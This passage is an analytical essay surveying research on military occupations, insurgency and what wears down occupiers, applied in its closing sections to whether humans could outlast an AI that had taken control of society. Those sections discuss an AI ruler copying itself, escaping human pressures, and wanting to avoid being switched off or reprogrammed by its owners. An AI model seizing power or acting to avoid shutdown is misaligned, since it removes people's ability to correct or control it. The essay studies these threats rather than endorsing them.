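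Other researchers have counted more occupations. *To Dictate the Peace* (Marcum 2015) lists 137 that resulted from wars between states from 1815 to 2003. Columbia University's *Student Bio* of Simon Collard-Wexler, who wrote a dissertation on violent resistance to occupation, mentions more than 160 since 1900. *Concluding Conquest* identifies 42 that began after the Second World War, 13 of which were ongoing when its data ended in 2014.

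### Success and failure

In Edelstein's view, an occupation succeeded if it secured the occupier's interests for the long term and the gains outweighed the losses. The losses include money and lives, but also new rivalries and opportunities the occupier missed elsewhere. He calls the American occupation of the Philippines a failure because it was long, required a major war against insurgents and antagonised Japan, even though the United States gained a military base there and the country eventually held elections.

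| Occupation began | Success | Mixed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1920 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 1943–45 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1967–82 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 13 |

Six of the seven successes date from the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War. They are Italy, West Germany, western Austria, Japan, the Ryukyu Islands south of Japan, and North Korea, which the Soviet Union occupied. The seventh is the allied occupation of France after Napoleon's final defeat.

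The occupied people often did not win when the occupier failed. Britain failed in Egypt by Edelstein's standard, but it stayed for 72 years. He also counts Israel's occupation of the West Bank and Gaza as a failure, although it had not ended when he wrote. If Israel's occupation is counted up to 2004, the median failed occupation lasted 12 years by his dates, and the median successful one lasted 7.

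### Why time works against the occupier

Edelstein argues that occupations need time but that time turns people against them. An occupier can't build a stable government or ensure that a former enemy is no longer a threat in a few months. But the longer it stays, the more impatient the occupied people become to govern themselves, and even a small nationalist minority can make the occupation too expensive. The occupier's own public also grows impatient, unless the country matters a great deal to it and the occupation seems to be making progress. Mack's argument about public impatience is similar, except that Edelstein's occupiers wanted to leave from the beginning.

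If an occupation goes badly, the occupier can leave with its aims unmet or stay at a growing cost. Britain stayed in Egypt, which it had invaded in 1882 to protect the Suez Canal and its economic interests. Prime Minister William Gladstone promised that the occupation would not last indefinitely. By one count, the British government declared nearly 120 times over the next 25 years that it intended to leave. Evelyn Baring, its chief representative in Cairo, said that many people arrived with "evacuation on the brain" and that all those he had seen changed their minds.

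The United States ended its four-year occupation of Cuba in 1902, and its military governor boasted of having built a republic there. It had to send troops back in 1906. Before leaving, the United States had made the Cubans accept the Platt Amendment, which committed it to intervene if there was unrest, so the losers of the 1905 elections had a reason to cause unrest.

Edelstein counts both occupations as failures. The historian Niall Ferguson considers Egypt a success because Britain kept its route through the canal and, in his view, improved Egyptians' lives. Their disagreement is partly about what Britain wanted. If Britain had come to value the canal more than leaving, it had become the kind of occupier that Edelstein excludes. Its intentions in 1882 were a very poor guide to how long the Egyptians would have to wait for it to leave.

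The lengths of the occupations are also in tension with Edelstein's claim that occupations usually have to be long to succeed. The successful occupations of France and North Korea lasted three years each, and Italy's lasted four. He could plausibly reply that successful occupiers finish early while failing ones stay on, but then the dates are not evidence that success takes a long time.

### What makes people put up with an occupier

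Edelstein thinks three conditions can give the occupier more time: the population needs help, both sides fear the same outside threat, and the occupier can credibly promise to leave.

| Edelstein's coding | Success | Mixed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Population needed help** | | | |
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Partly | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| No | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| **Threat to the territory** | | | |
| Outside threat that both sides feared | 6 | 1 | 0 |
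| Threat from groups inside it | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Neither | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| **Promise to leave** | | | |
| Credible | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Partly credible | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Not credible | 0 | 2 | 10 |

A country ruined by war needs help rebuilding, and few of its people remain loyal to the government that led them to defeat. South Korea, by contrast, had suffered little damage in the Second World War and had just escaped decades of Japanese rule. Koreans wanted independence, and many resented the American troops who arrived in 1945.

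An outside threat helps an occupation only if the occupier and the population both fear it. The population then has a reason to want the occupier's protection, and the occupier has a reason to keep paying for it. Britain worried that France would take the Suez Canal, but the Egyptians wanted no European occupier at all. John McCloy, who headed the American administration in West Germany from 1949, recalled that in Berlin, where Soviet forces were close by, "we could do no wrong", while people further away were more inclined to criticise. Divisions inside a country make an occupation harder, since some groups will see the occupier as an obstacle to their own plans.

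Occupiers struggle to make people believe they will leave. An occupier in firm control can ignore its own deadline, and if people believe the deadline, its enemies can wait. Miller made the same complaint about Obama's timetable in Afghanistan. Edelstein prefers returning power gradually in exchange for cooperation. As the Allies advanced north through Italy, they handed areas behind the front back to Italian authorities, which showed people elsewhere that they meant to do the same there. Sharing the occupation with other countries, or getting an international body's approval, did not guarantee success. Of the nine occupations with one or the other, four succeeded, two had mixed results and three failed.

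### Japan and Haiti

Japan met all three conditions to some degree. Bombing had destroyed large parts of its cities, and the government that started the war was discredited. The United States sent 450,000 troops but ruled mostly through Japanese officials, partly because few Americans knew the language. It kept the emperor as a symbol and soon introduced a new constitution, which suggested that it planned to let the Japanese govern themselves again.

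After 1947, as the Cold War changed American priorities, the United States abandoned much of its reform programme, purged communists and helped rebuild Japanese industry. Many Japanese who had welcomed the Americans as liberators were disillusioned. But the conservative prime minister, Yoshida Shigeru, believed that American troops had saved Japan from being divided like Germany and Korea. According to research by the historian John Dower that Edelstein cites, Stalin may already have given up on Japan. The shared fear of the Soviet Union could have helped the occupation even if it was unjustified.

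Japan was also cheap to occupy for its size, because it paid twice as much towards the occupation as it received in American aid. The occupation ended in 1952 after almost seven years, though American troops have stayed in Japan by treaty ever since.

Marcum explains Japan differently. He thinks an occupier mainly has to influence the country's political elite, who expect to suffer heavily at home for doing what it wants. He argues that Japanese politicians resisted American demands over the constitution, the economy and rearmament, and that the Americans succeeded by leaving them able only to comply or refuse. He also points out that France met the allies' demands after 1815 although no outside threat united France and the allies. If he is right, the Japanese went along less willingly than Edelstein suggests.

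The United States had much less reason to persist in Haiti. Marines landed there in 1915 to keep Germany away from the approaches to the Panama Canal and to protect American bondholders. Germany's defeat in 1918 removed the threat, and Haitians had never asked for help. The Marines ran the country through Haitian politicians. Colonel Smedley Butler, a senior officer there, said of the elections that "our candidates always win", and few people regarded the winners as legitimate.

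The Marines put down a rural revolt by 1920, killing perhaps 2,000 Haitians, yet the Americans stayed another fourteen years. They felt responsible for American investments, which had grown during the occupation. In December 1929 Marines fired into a crowd at Les Cayes and killed at least a dozen people. President Herbert Hoover then sent a commission, which recommended preparing to leave, and the last Marines left in 1934. Edelstein found few lasting benefits for Haitian society or for relations between the two countries.

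The United States also used a smaller force in Haiti relative to the population, about one soldier for every thousand people, compared with about one for every 160 at the start in Japan. The small force helps explain both why the United States achieved so little in Haiti and why it stayed so long. Keeping 2,000 men there cost little, so it could remain for nineteen years in a country that hardly mattered to it.

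### How much the counts can show

These results are unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the seven successes were distributed at random among the 24 occupations, the probability that six or more would be among the seven with a shared outside threat is about 1 in 2,900. But this calculation treats the occupations as independent, and the seven with a shared threat all grew out of the same world war, with the United States taking part in six of them.

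The other conditions overlap with the threat. In four occupations the population clearly needed help and shared the occupier's fear of an outside enemy. All four succeeded, and all began between 1943 and 1945. Several other things set those years apart, including Germany's and Japan's total defeat, America's enormous wealth and the size of the armies already in place. We can't tell from the counts how much each factor mattered.

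The 17 occupations without a shared outside threat are a better test of whether needing help matters. In 11 of them, Edelstein judged that the population did not need help, and all 11 failed. In the other six, the population needed help at least partly. One of those succeeded, three had mixed results and two failed. This is some evidence that need matters on its own, though six cases are very few.

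The results also depend heavily on how Edelstein classified each case. He coded Cambodia in 1979 as not needing help, although the Khmer Rouge had just killed or starved more than a million and a half people. He was judging whether the population recognised a need for the occupation, which is hard to tell apart from whether it accepted the occupier. Edelstein acknowledges that his three conditions are effects of success as well as causes. People are more likely to believe a popular occupier's promises and to fear its enemies.

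The case of Austria shows how much judgement went into classifying occupations as successes or failures. Austria became neutral in 1955, though the Western powers and the Soviet Union had each wanted it in their own bloc. Edelstein counts this as a success for the Western powers in the west and a failure for the Soviet Union in the east. The distinction is defensible because Austria became a democracy with an open economy, as the Western powers had hoped.

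He also reports that occupiers who tried to remake a country's politics and economy at least partly succeeded in nine of 17 attempts, while those with narrower security aims did so in two of seven. This difference disappears without the occupations that began in 1943–45, because the ambitious occupiers' record falls to two of nine.

Edelstein's forecast for Iraq held up better. He left the unfinished occupations of Bosnia, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq out of his counts, but predicted that Iraq was heading for failure because it met none of his conditions. American troops left in 2011 and returned in 2014 to fight the Islamic State, much as they had returned to Cuba. Afghanistan, where he had classified the threat as internal, fell to the Taliban in 2021. These results are some evidence for his theory because it could not have been fitted to them, though many other people also expected trouble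 in Iraq.

*Occupational Hazards* (2008), the book that grew out of the article, covers 26 cases. The Cato Institute's notice for a talk about the book describes the same problem, that occupiers need time but provoke resistance. The two extra cases could not change the overall picture much, because even if both were successes and the earlier verdicts stood, half of the 26 occupations would still have failed.

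#### Occupiers that mean to stay

For the question of outlasting a ruler, the study's most important limit is that it counts only occupiers that plan to give the territory back. Such a state has usually decided that it can live without the territory, so Edelstein largely chose occupiers with limited stakes. His study leaves out France in Algeria and Portugal in Africa, as well as the rulers of the Baltic states, East Timor, Tibet and Chechnya. Its failure rate of 54 per cent cannot be applied to any occupier that means to stay, and it would not apply to an AI ruler either.

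Annexation may also affect people differently from occupation. Cannella, Makarin and Pique found that repression in territory that Nazi Germany temporarily annexed had lasting political effects beyond those of military occupation.

### When occupied people resist

Edelstein treats nationalist resistance as the normal response to a long occupation, but other research suggests that it varies widely. One explanation is that people resist less when some of their own leaders hold power. *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule* (Ferwerda and Miller, 2014) tested this in wartime France. After the armistice of 1940, Germany governed the north and west directly and left much of the south to a French government based at Vichy. The line between the zones often separated neighbouring communes, the smallest units of French local government, that were otherwise much alike. Ferwerda and Miller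 compared communes close to the line and found significantly less resistance on the Vichy side. They concluded that political groups with a share in government were less likely to resist, and that violence was higher where excluded groups were strong.

Kocher and Monteiro (2016) replied in *Lines of Demarcation* that the Germans had not drawn the line at random. They had placed it partly to keep important railways on their own side, and the Resistance sabotaged railways. Using Ferwerda and Miller's data, Kocher and Monteiro separated communes with a double-track railway from those without one.

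| Communes within 10 km of the line | Average acts of sabotage, German zone | Average acts of sabotage, Vichy zone |
|---|---|---|
| With a double-track railway | 2.81 | 2.61 |
| Without one | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Once the railways are taken into account, the difference between the zones almost disappears. Ferwerda and Miller's original comparison also left out the communes that the line ran through, because researchers could not tell on which side an act of sabotage had occurred. By Kocher and Monteiro's count, that removed 106 of the 119 communes within 2.5 kilometres of the line, where the comparison should have been most reliable.

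Ferwerda and Miller responded in a 2015 working paper, but the railway explanation seems better. It does not prove that self-government made no difference. The comparison leaves out communes that the demarcation line crossed, so it includes only 31 that had a double-track railway and lay within five kilometres of the line. Those in the German zone averaged 3.4 acts of sabotage, against 2.3 in the Vichy zone. With so few communes, the gap could easily be chance, but it could also be a real effect.

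If the railways explain the pattern, the amount of sabotage in a place is a poor measure of how much its people hated the occupier. The Resistance attacked where it could do damage, often in coordination with the Allies. Monteiro and Kocher's *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44* reports an early result from a database built from about 160,000 file cards. Both resistance and German repression were linked to the local strength of the far left and far right, so the French were partly fighting one another.

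Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro argue in *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance* (2018) that nationalism itself can lead people to accept an occupier or work with it. In France, competition between political parties and the international situation kept nationalism from turning into general resistance. This weakens the idea that a long occupation will eventually unite the population against it.

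Researchers who study only places where people fought back can also misjudge what caused the fighting. According to a well-known theory, groups use suicide attacks to force democracies to end occupations. Collard-Wexler, Pischedda and Smith (2014) objected that the evidence for this theory suffered from this selection bias and mixed foreign occupations with other kinds of conflict.

A study of Soviet rule, described in Good Authority's *when do people resist occupation*, found that the best predictor of armed uprisings was whether people had gone to schools that taught a national identity before the Soviets arrived. The length of the occupation and the Soviets' treatment of people were weaker predictors. Where the Soviets had opened the first schools, the population was remarkably loyal. The sociologist Michael Hechter argued in *Alien Rule* (2013) that people can come to accept foreign rulers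 who govern fairly and effectively. If so, an occupier could reduce resistance by behaving well and might even benefit from staying longer, but the Soviet study suggests otherwise.

The Baltic partisans fit this pattern because their countries had run their own schools for two decades before the Soviet annexation. East Timor is an exception. Portugal had left most Timorese without schooling, yet they still rejected Indonesian rule.

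## Statistics on small wars: resolve, strategy and war aims

Edelstein studied only 24 occupations, and he left out every power that meant to stay. Researchers who count wars instead of occupations have far more cases, including colonial conquests. In a later book, Arreguín-Toft reported that the stronger side had won 71.5 per cent of 200 lopsided wars since 1800. Its share of wins fell from 88 per cent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 49 per cent in the second half of the twentieth.

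He used the same measure of power as for Vietnam, and counted a war as lopsided if half the stronger side's total was at least five times the weaker side's total. He calls these wars asymmetric, using the word more broadly than Mack did. His list includes the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and the Six-Day War of 1967, which Japan and Israel won as the weaker sides. Neither war had much to do with guerrillas or occupation.

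He also counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong side. That makes sense for studying why superior power failed to produce a victory, but it makes the figures less useful for judging how often people get rid of a stronger ruler, because a deadlock may leave the ruler in place.

### Arreguín-Toft's objections to Mack

Arreguín-Toft's first objection, which he also raised over Vietnam, is that a state's power is a poor guide to how much it cares about winning. Britain was vastly stronger than the two Boer republics it fought from 1899 to 1902, but its leaders thought they had a lot at stake. They believed the empire depended on India, India on the sea route around the Cape, and that route on control of southern Africa. A state may also care more about winning once it has started fighting.

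He also objected that Mack cannot explain why some of these wars end quickly and others drag on. Political attrition takes time, so it can work only if the strong side fails to win quickly. Mack had suggested that guerrilla warfare causes the delay. Arreguín-Toft answered that weak sides do not always use it, and that some that do still lose quickly.

His third objection is that Mack's argument doesn't explain why strong sides would do worse over time while the gap in power stays the same. This is a serious problem for Mack's claim that the structure of the conflict fixes the stakes, but less so for the broader argument that the side with more at stake tends to outlast the other. The stakes could have changed even though the gap in power did not. Nationalism spread during these two centuries, and people who think of themselves as a nation may value self-rule more than their great-grandparents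 did. Arreguín-Toft mentions this explanation but does not test it statistically.

### Matched and mismatched strategies

His own explanation, which he also applied to Vietnam, is that the strong side tends to win when both sides use the same approach, direct or indirect, and to lose when their approaches differ. The indirect approach is guerrilla warfare for the weak side and, for the strong side, what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mainly by attacking civilians and prisoners.

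| Expected winner | Weak side defends directly | Weak side fights as guerrillas |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong side attacks directly** | Strong side, quickly | Weak side |
| **Strong side uses barbarism** | Weak side | Strong side |

Guerrillas give up land and villages to gain time. An army that cannot tell them from civilians kills civilians, whose relatives then join the guerrillas. As the war drags on, the stronger side's leaders have to escalate or look incompetent, and either one adds to the pressure at home to end the war.

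Barbarism against a direct defence has mostly meant bombing cities, which Arreguín-Toft thinks usually stiffens resistance, as it did in London in 1940. He expects barbarism to work against guerrillas, because they need a sanctuary and people to feed them, and a ruthless enough army can destroy both. Russia fought the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus from 1830 to 1859 and made little progress while they could ambush its columns in the beech forests of Chechnya. The Russians eventually cut down most of the forest, brought up heavy artillery and destroyed the mountain strongholds.

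Guerrillas therefore rely on some restraint from the enemy. In March 1900, after the British captured one of their capitals, the Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to keep fighting. They chose guerrilla war, and the deciding factor was their faith in British civility. The British then moved Boer families into concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and the Boers lost the war.

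Arreguín-Toft does not recommend any of this. He says barbarism "invariably backfires" when the aim is long-term political control, and cites the French use of torture in Algiers. "Invariably" is too strong, because the Soviet Union used mass deportations in the Baltic states and kept control for decades.

To test the theory, he classified both sides' strategies in every war where the historical record allowed it. Strong sides won 76 per cent of the wars in which the two approaches matched, and weak sides won 63 per cent of those in which they differed. A difference this large would hardly ever arise by chance. Nor did it depend on foreign help, since weak sides without any were still three times as likely to win mismatched wars as matched ones. Matched wars lasted 2.69 years on average and mismatched wars 4.86.

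### How much strategy explains

In Arreguín-Toft's published list of wars, the two sides' approaches differed in only 22, and the weak side won 14 of those. The approaches matched in roughly 150, and the weak side won 36. A mismatch makes the strong side's defeat much more likely, but 36 of its 50 defeats came in wars that the theory predicts it should have won, so those need another explanation.

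The theory also accounts for only a small part of the trend. The table's last column covers only the wars whose strategies he could classify.

| Period | Strong side won | Approaches differed |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 88.2% | 5.9% |
| 1850–99 | 79.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–49 | 65.1% | 16.1% |
| 1950–99 | 48.8% | 22.2% |

Mismatches rose from 5.9 to 22.2 per cent of wars as strong sides began to lose more often. If strong sides had always won 76 per cent of matched wars and 37 per cent of mismatched ones, this rise would have lowered their overall success rate by only about 6 percentage points, but the rate fell by 39. Strong sides also lost more of the matched wars, about one in five before 1950 and two in five afterwards.

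The classifications are questionable. The list puts Indochina, Algeria, Vietnam and Afghanistan among the matched wars, although he says in a footnote that he treated Vietnam as a mismatch. Counting all four as mismatched would help his theory, because the weak side would then have won 18 of 26 mismatched wars, or 69 per cent. He also lists East Timor in 1974–75 as a war the strong side did not win, although Indonesia invaded at the end of 1975 and stayed until 1999.

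Such problems are hard to avoid when a long war has to be put in a single category. If the strategies changed during a war, Arreguín-Toft used the final pair, and if several kinds of fighting went on at once, he decided which had mattered most. The Caucasus war lasted 29 years, but he counted it as matched because the two sides' strategies matched at the end. He reports that the pattern was even stronger when he scored each phase of a war separately. But deciding who won a phase also takes judgement, as his treatment of Vietnam showed.

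Resolve may also affect the choice of strategy. Guerrillas leave their homes, farms and families in the enemy's hands, so a people must be strongly committed to fight this way for years. After its army surrendered to the Prussians at Sedan in 1870, France had the terrain and popular support for a guerrilla war. Its leaders considered one but gave in when they faced losing Paris. If mostly determined peoples choose guerrilla warfare, some of its success is due to their determination, and the results cannot separate that effect from the effect of the strategy.

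### What the strong side wants

The political scientist Patricia Sullivan looked at the strong side's aims instead. Her 2007 article, *War Aims and War Outcomes*, covers 122 wars and military interventions since the Second World War in which the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker opponent. The stronger state failed to achieve its objective in 39 per cent of them, according to *Study finds that weaker nations prevail in 39 percent of military conflicts*, a press release from the University of Georgia, where she then taught.

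Sullivan objected that people usually infer resolve after the fact, so they can use it to explain any outcome. Before the Gulf War of 1991, many analysts expected a hard fight against a determined Iraqi army. The Americans and their allies drove it out of Kuwait within weeks, but if they had failed, people could easily have attributed the failure to Iraqi resolve. She also doubted strategy as an explanation, since a powerful country can absorb the losses from a bad strategy and switch to a better one.

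In her theory, a strong state goes to war only if it expects to win with smaller losses than it is willing to bear, and it fails when it has underestimated those losses badly enough. Suppose it will bear losses of 12 and expects to lose 4. If victory requires losses of 8, the state has underestimated its losses by half but still wins. If victory requires 16, it gives up before winning.

The likely size of the mistake depends on the aim. A state that wants to seize a city or destroy an army mainly needs to know the enemy's forces, and it can count tanks and aircraft. A state with a coercive aim, which wants the enemy to stop doing something, needs to know how much the enemy will suffer before giving in. Nobody can measure that in advance, and even the enemy may not know. Strong states should therefore misjudge what victory will require, and so fail, more often when their aims are coercive.

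Sullivan placed each war aim on a scale from brute force to coercion. The predicted chance of success was over 75 per cent at the brute-force end and about 20 per cent at the coercive end. Troop numbers, regime type and relative power did not predict success. Her full model also included whether the opponent was a state or an insurgent group, and whether each side had allies.

The model gave the Soviet Union a 7 per cent chance of success in Afghanistan and the United States a 93 per cent chance in the Gulf War. The 2003 Iraq war started near the brute-force end of the scale, with an almost 70 per cent chance of removing Saddam Hussein's government. Once the aim became keeping a new government in power, which required Iraqis to support it, the chance of success fell to just under 26 per cent, with an estimated duration of ten years.

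The model classified 80 per cent of the conflicts correctly. Always betting on the stronger state would have been right 61 per cent of the time, so the improvement is useful but not huge. Sullivan also knew how Afghanistan and the Gulf War had ended when she built the model, but Iraq was a real forecast. American troops left Iraq after nearly nine years, close to her estimate. People still disagree about whether the war succeeded. The government that the Americans helped set up has survived, but the war cost far more than they expected. Either way, a single case could not confirm or refute a forecast of a 26 per cent chance.

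The distinction between aims may help explain why the Soviet Union kept Lithuania but left Afghanistan, although its losses were similar. It wanted territory in Lithuania and a friendly government in Afghanistan. Algeria fits this explanation less neatly. France wanted the territory and held it militarily, but needed a huge army to do so because Algerians kept fighting. An army can seize land by force alone, but to keep it, the occupier needs either the people's compliance or the willingness to keep paying for the army.

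### Democracies and dictatorships

Mack expected dictatorships to lose the will to fight much as democracies do, but Gil Merom argued in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003) that democracies have a special handicap. As *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) summarises his argument, educated middle-class voters will accept neither the casualties nor the moral compromises that defeating insurgents requires. A government can often save its own soldiers' lives by being more brutal, but brutality outrages many of the same voters. France's war in Algeria was one of Merom's main cases.

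In his book, Arreguín-Toft gives further reasons why a dictatorship might fight better. It controls what its people hear about the war, can shoot soldiers who hesitate, need not feed its prisoners, and does not answer to the families of the dead. But he adds that controlling the news helps only if the public would otherwise have opposed the war, and that both kinds of regime change under pressure: democracies restrict civil liberties in wartime, and Stalin made peace with the Orthodox Church during the Second World War.

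Case studies of defeated democracies cannot establish that democracies fight insurgents worse than dictatorships do, because they do not show how dictatorships would have done. Lyall (2010), in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?*, identified this problem in most earlier research. He also noticed that democracies typically fight abroad, as occupiers in wars of choice, while most dictatorships face rebels at home. If democracies lose more often, the reason could be where they fight rather than how they are governed.

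Lyall used data on insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 to compare wars fought by democracies with wars fought by dictatorships in otherwise similar circumstances, a method called matching. He found no relationship between democracy and either the outcome or the length of the war. According to a RAND Corporation study cited in an article on War on the Rocks, dictatorships won 16 of their 40 wars against insurgents outright and lost 12, and most of the rest ended with gains for both sides. The article describes this record as almost as good as that of democracies.

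Lyall's failure to find a difference between democracies and dictatorships counts against Merom's claim that democracies are especially bad at these wars. It does not prove that there is no difference, particularly because few dictatorships have fought long wars abroad that resemble those of the democracies. Merom may still be right about how democracies lose them. Portugal and the Soviet Union also gave up, but not because of voters.

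The result also fits the argument from stakes fairly well. A government fighting rebels at home risks losing power, while an occupier usually risks much less. If democracies do no worse once the comparison accounts for this difference, they may have lost abroad more because they were fighting far from home than because they held elections.

### Armies that cannot find the insurgents

Lyall and Wilson had a different explanation for the strong side's decline. They built a dataset of 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, and included only wars in which the rebels used guerrilla tactics, to avoid comparing guerrilla wars with conventional ones. In their data, the decline was just as sharp for other states as for great powers.

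| Share of insurgencies the state defeated | Before the First World War | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Great powers | 81% | 40% |
| Other states | 80% | 33% |

These figures also count draws as failures. Neither of the earlier theories can explain them alone. All of these rebels used guerrilla warfare, yet states still beat four-fifths of them before 1914, so guerrilla warfare cannot be the whole explanation for the defeats. Arreguín-Toft could answer that nineteenth-century armies were brutal enough to make guerrilla warfare fail. Low stakes cannot be the whole explanation either, since many of the smaller states were fighting rebels on their own territory and had as much to lose as anyone.

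Lyall and Wilson attribute modern armies' defeats in small wars to their reliance on vehicles. Until the First World War, most armies got their food and fodder from the people around them, often by force. Soldiers who had to do this every day learned the local languages and rivalries, and recruited informers. A modern army brings its fuel, spare parts and food from home and lives on large bases. Many of its soldiers drive and repair machines, so fewer can patrol villages on foot. It therefore knows less about who the insurgents are and is more likely to punish the wrong people.

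To test this, they divided each state's number of soldiers by its number of armoured vehicles in the year before the war and sorted the results into four levels. In wars after 1917, the estimated chance of victory was half as high at the most mechanised level as at the least. States won 4 of the 32 wars in which they used more than 25 helicopters, and 41 of the 103 in which they did not. The link with vehicles also held within single decades, so it is not just a result of armies gaining vehicles while empires were collapsing.

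The size of the effect is very uncertain. Lyall and Wilson give a range of 7 to 89 per cent for the halving. They estimate a fall of 89 per cent, with a range reaching 155 per cent, for the larger change from armies that lived off the land to modern ones. No probability can fall by more than 100 per cent, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003–04. The 4th Infantry Division had about ten soldiers for each armoured vehicle, and the 101st Airborne had nearly 68 for each of its vehicles, most of them unarmoured. The 101st sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mainly on foot. A force of 35,000 built around the 4th sent out 169 a day, mostly in vehicles. One soldier from the 101st said, "It's impossible to conduct 'eye/hand' contact at 20-30 miles an hour". Lyall and Wilson judge that the 101st learned far more about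 its area and did better there.

They rightly call this comparison suggestive. Wilson had served in Iraq as a division's chief of plans, and the interviews and survey covered only 25 people. The 4th also had to control Tikrit, the home of Saddam Hussein and many of his generals. The 101st's advantage did not last. Its officers found that Iraqis told them less as the end of their tour approached, because informers did not yet trust the division's replacement. In November 2004, months after the division had gone home, insurgents overran much of Mosul, the largest city in its former area. Afghan soldiers made a calculation similar to the informers' after the Doha agreement.

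Mechanisation may also be partly a sign of low resolve. Armies use armour and helicopters to keep their soldiers alive, and a country that cares little about a war has a strong reason to fight it that way. Lyall and Wilson counted the vehicles before each war began, so that war cannot have caused the number. But a country that regularly fights distant wars with little public support might build such an army. Insurgents would then face an opponent that knew less about them and was also less willing to lose soldiers.

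### What the data can say about resolve

None of these researchers had a good measure of prewar resolve. Arreguín-Toft used gaps in power to test Mack's theory and had no separate measure of the stakes. Sullivan assumed in her theory that a target's tolerance of losses is hidden.

Lyall and Wilson's record of whether the state was an outside occupier comes closest to measuring stakes in advance. After 1917, occupiers were about 59 per cent less likely than other states to defeat insurgents, with a range from 27 to 86 per cent. This fits the argument from stakes, because occupiers, unlike most local governments, can go home. But occupiers also know less about the country, and Lyall and Wilson interpret the result as a sign of nationalism.

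The earlier wars help a little in choosing between these explanations. Before 1918, being an occupier made no detectable difference to the outcome. Nineteenth-century occupiers could also go home, so being able to leave cannot by itself make an occupier lose. Something else must have changed. The occupied may have become more determined, the occupiers may have come to value colonies less, or their armies may have become worse at finding guerrillas. The first two are changes in resolve and would support a version of Mack's argument in which stakes vary over time, while the third is unrelated to resolve.

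Foreign support for the insurgents had an even larger estimated effect. When insurgents had both outside aid and a refuge across the border, the state's chance of winning was 87 per cent lower than when they had neither. Such help can let insurgents hold out longer without changing how much they care about winning, so researchers who ignore it could easily mistake well-supplied insurgents for unusually stubborn ones.

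Newer data will not necessarily solve this. Sullivan helped build a later dataset called STAC, which records strategies and tactics in armed conflicts. The *STAC Codebook and updated Bibliography September 2019* (2019) treats a conflict without a settlement or a rebel takeover as over when deaths stay below 25 a year for at least two years. Researchers need a rule like this, but insurgents who stop fighting in order to wait can look the same in the data as insurgents who have given up. The Vietnamese communists largely stopped fighting in 1954 and took up arms again a few years later.

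Many of the clearest mismatches never become wars, because the side that can see it will lose stays out or gives in. Resolve could therefore matter a great deal and still be only weakly correlated with victory in the wars that do break out. This selection may also help explain why Sullivan found that relative power did not predict success.

Strong rulers get their way more often than 71.5 per cent of the time, because that figure counts only people who fought hard enough for historians to record a war. It leaves out populations that hated their rulers but saw no chance of winning. Some who did fight are missing too. Lyall and Wilson found 105 insurgencies from before 1900 but think this is too low, because some states may have destroyed the insurgents and their societies so completely that no record survived.

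## Whether an AI ruler would lose the will to rule

France, Portugal, the Soviet Union and the United States all gave up wars they could have gone on fighting. Pressures at home or among their allies changed what their leaders wanted or were free to do. If an AI had already taken control of human society, whether people could outlast it would depend largely on how many of the same pressures acted on it.

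### The pressures that wore down human occupiers

| Pressure | Where it mattered | Would an AI ruler face it? |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | United States in Vietnam | No, unless it let people vote on its rule |
| Conscripts | Portugal, Rhodesia, the American army in Vietnam | Only if it relied on human soldiers |
| Rival elites | Portugal | Only if several AIs shared power |
| New leaders | Soviet Union, Indonesia | Not through death, but perhaps through new versions of itself |
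| Moral protest | France, United States in Vietnam | Only if it had moral concerns, or needed people who did |
| Competing uses of resources | Soviet Union, United States in Afghanistan | Yes, if it had any goal besides ruling |
| Foreign governments | France in Algeria, Rhodesia, Indonesia | No, if it ruled everywhere |

Having no voters would probably matter least. Portugal and the Soviet Union withdrew without a free election, and Lyall found no link between democracy and losing to insurgents. Conscripts matter more, because human soldiers can refuse orders, emigrate or overthrow the government, as the Portuguese captains did. An AI that policed with reliable machines would avoid this problem, but it would still be vulnerable wherever it needed people's cooperation.

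The biggest difference is in leadership. In Moscow, Lisbon and Jakarta, the policy changed only after the leader did, but an AI does not grow old. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to train an AI to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Nobody in such a government would have been waiting, as Gorbachev was, for a chance to change its policies.

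An AI ruler could still change in other ways. It would presumably learn from experience, and it might build more capable versions of itself, which would be successors of sorts if their goals differed slightly from its own.

Moral protest works only if the ruler cares about it or depends on people who do. French newspapers could threaten the war effort by turning readers against torture, because those readers' taxes and sons kept the war going. An AI might have moral concerns of its own, but if it ruled because it was convinced people were better off that way, it could discount their protests as mistaken.

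A ruler of the whole world would face no foreign pressure. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, described how other states may overtake a badly governed one, invade it or take in its emigrants, and how their example can inspire reform or revolution at home. Losing these outside checks would be a serious loss for the people living under a single world ruler, given how much the Algerians and the Timorese owed to governments elsewhere.

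Competing uses of resources are the pressure most likely to remain. Gorbachev would not risk an arms agreement for Kabul, and Biden wanted to concentrate on China. An AI with other goals would also want its energy and computing power for them. It might also conclude, as the Soviet leaders did, that holding on was not achieving anything. That is more likely if its aim is coercive, such as getting people to work for it willingly, than if it only wants to hold territory and power stations.

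#### Nowhere to withdraw to

Mack's argument begins with the fact that insurgents cannot invade the occupier's homeland. France could leave Algeria without putting its own survival at risk. An AI ruler might have no safe homeland to withdraw to. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that the companies that own AI systems will want to switch off or reprogram any system whose goals differ even partly from their own. A system that shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals is worth much less to the owner than a replacement that shares 80 per cent. An AI that has been switched off cannot achieve its goals, whatever they are.

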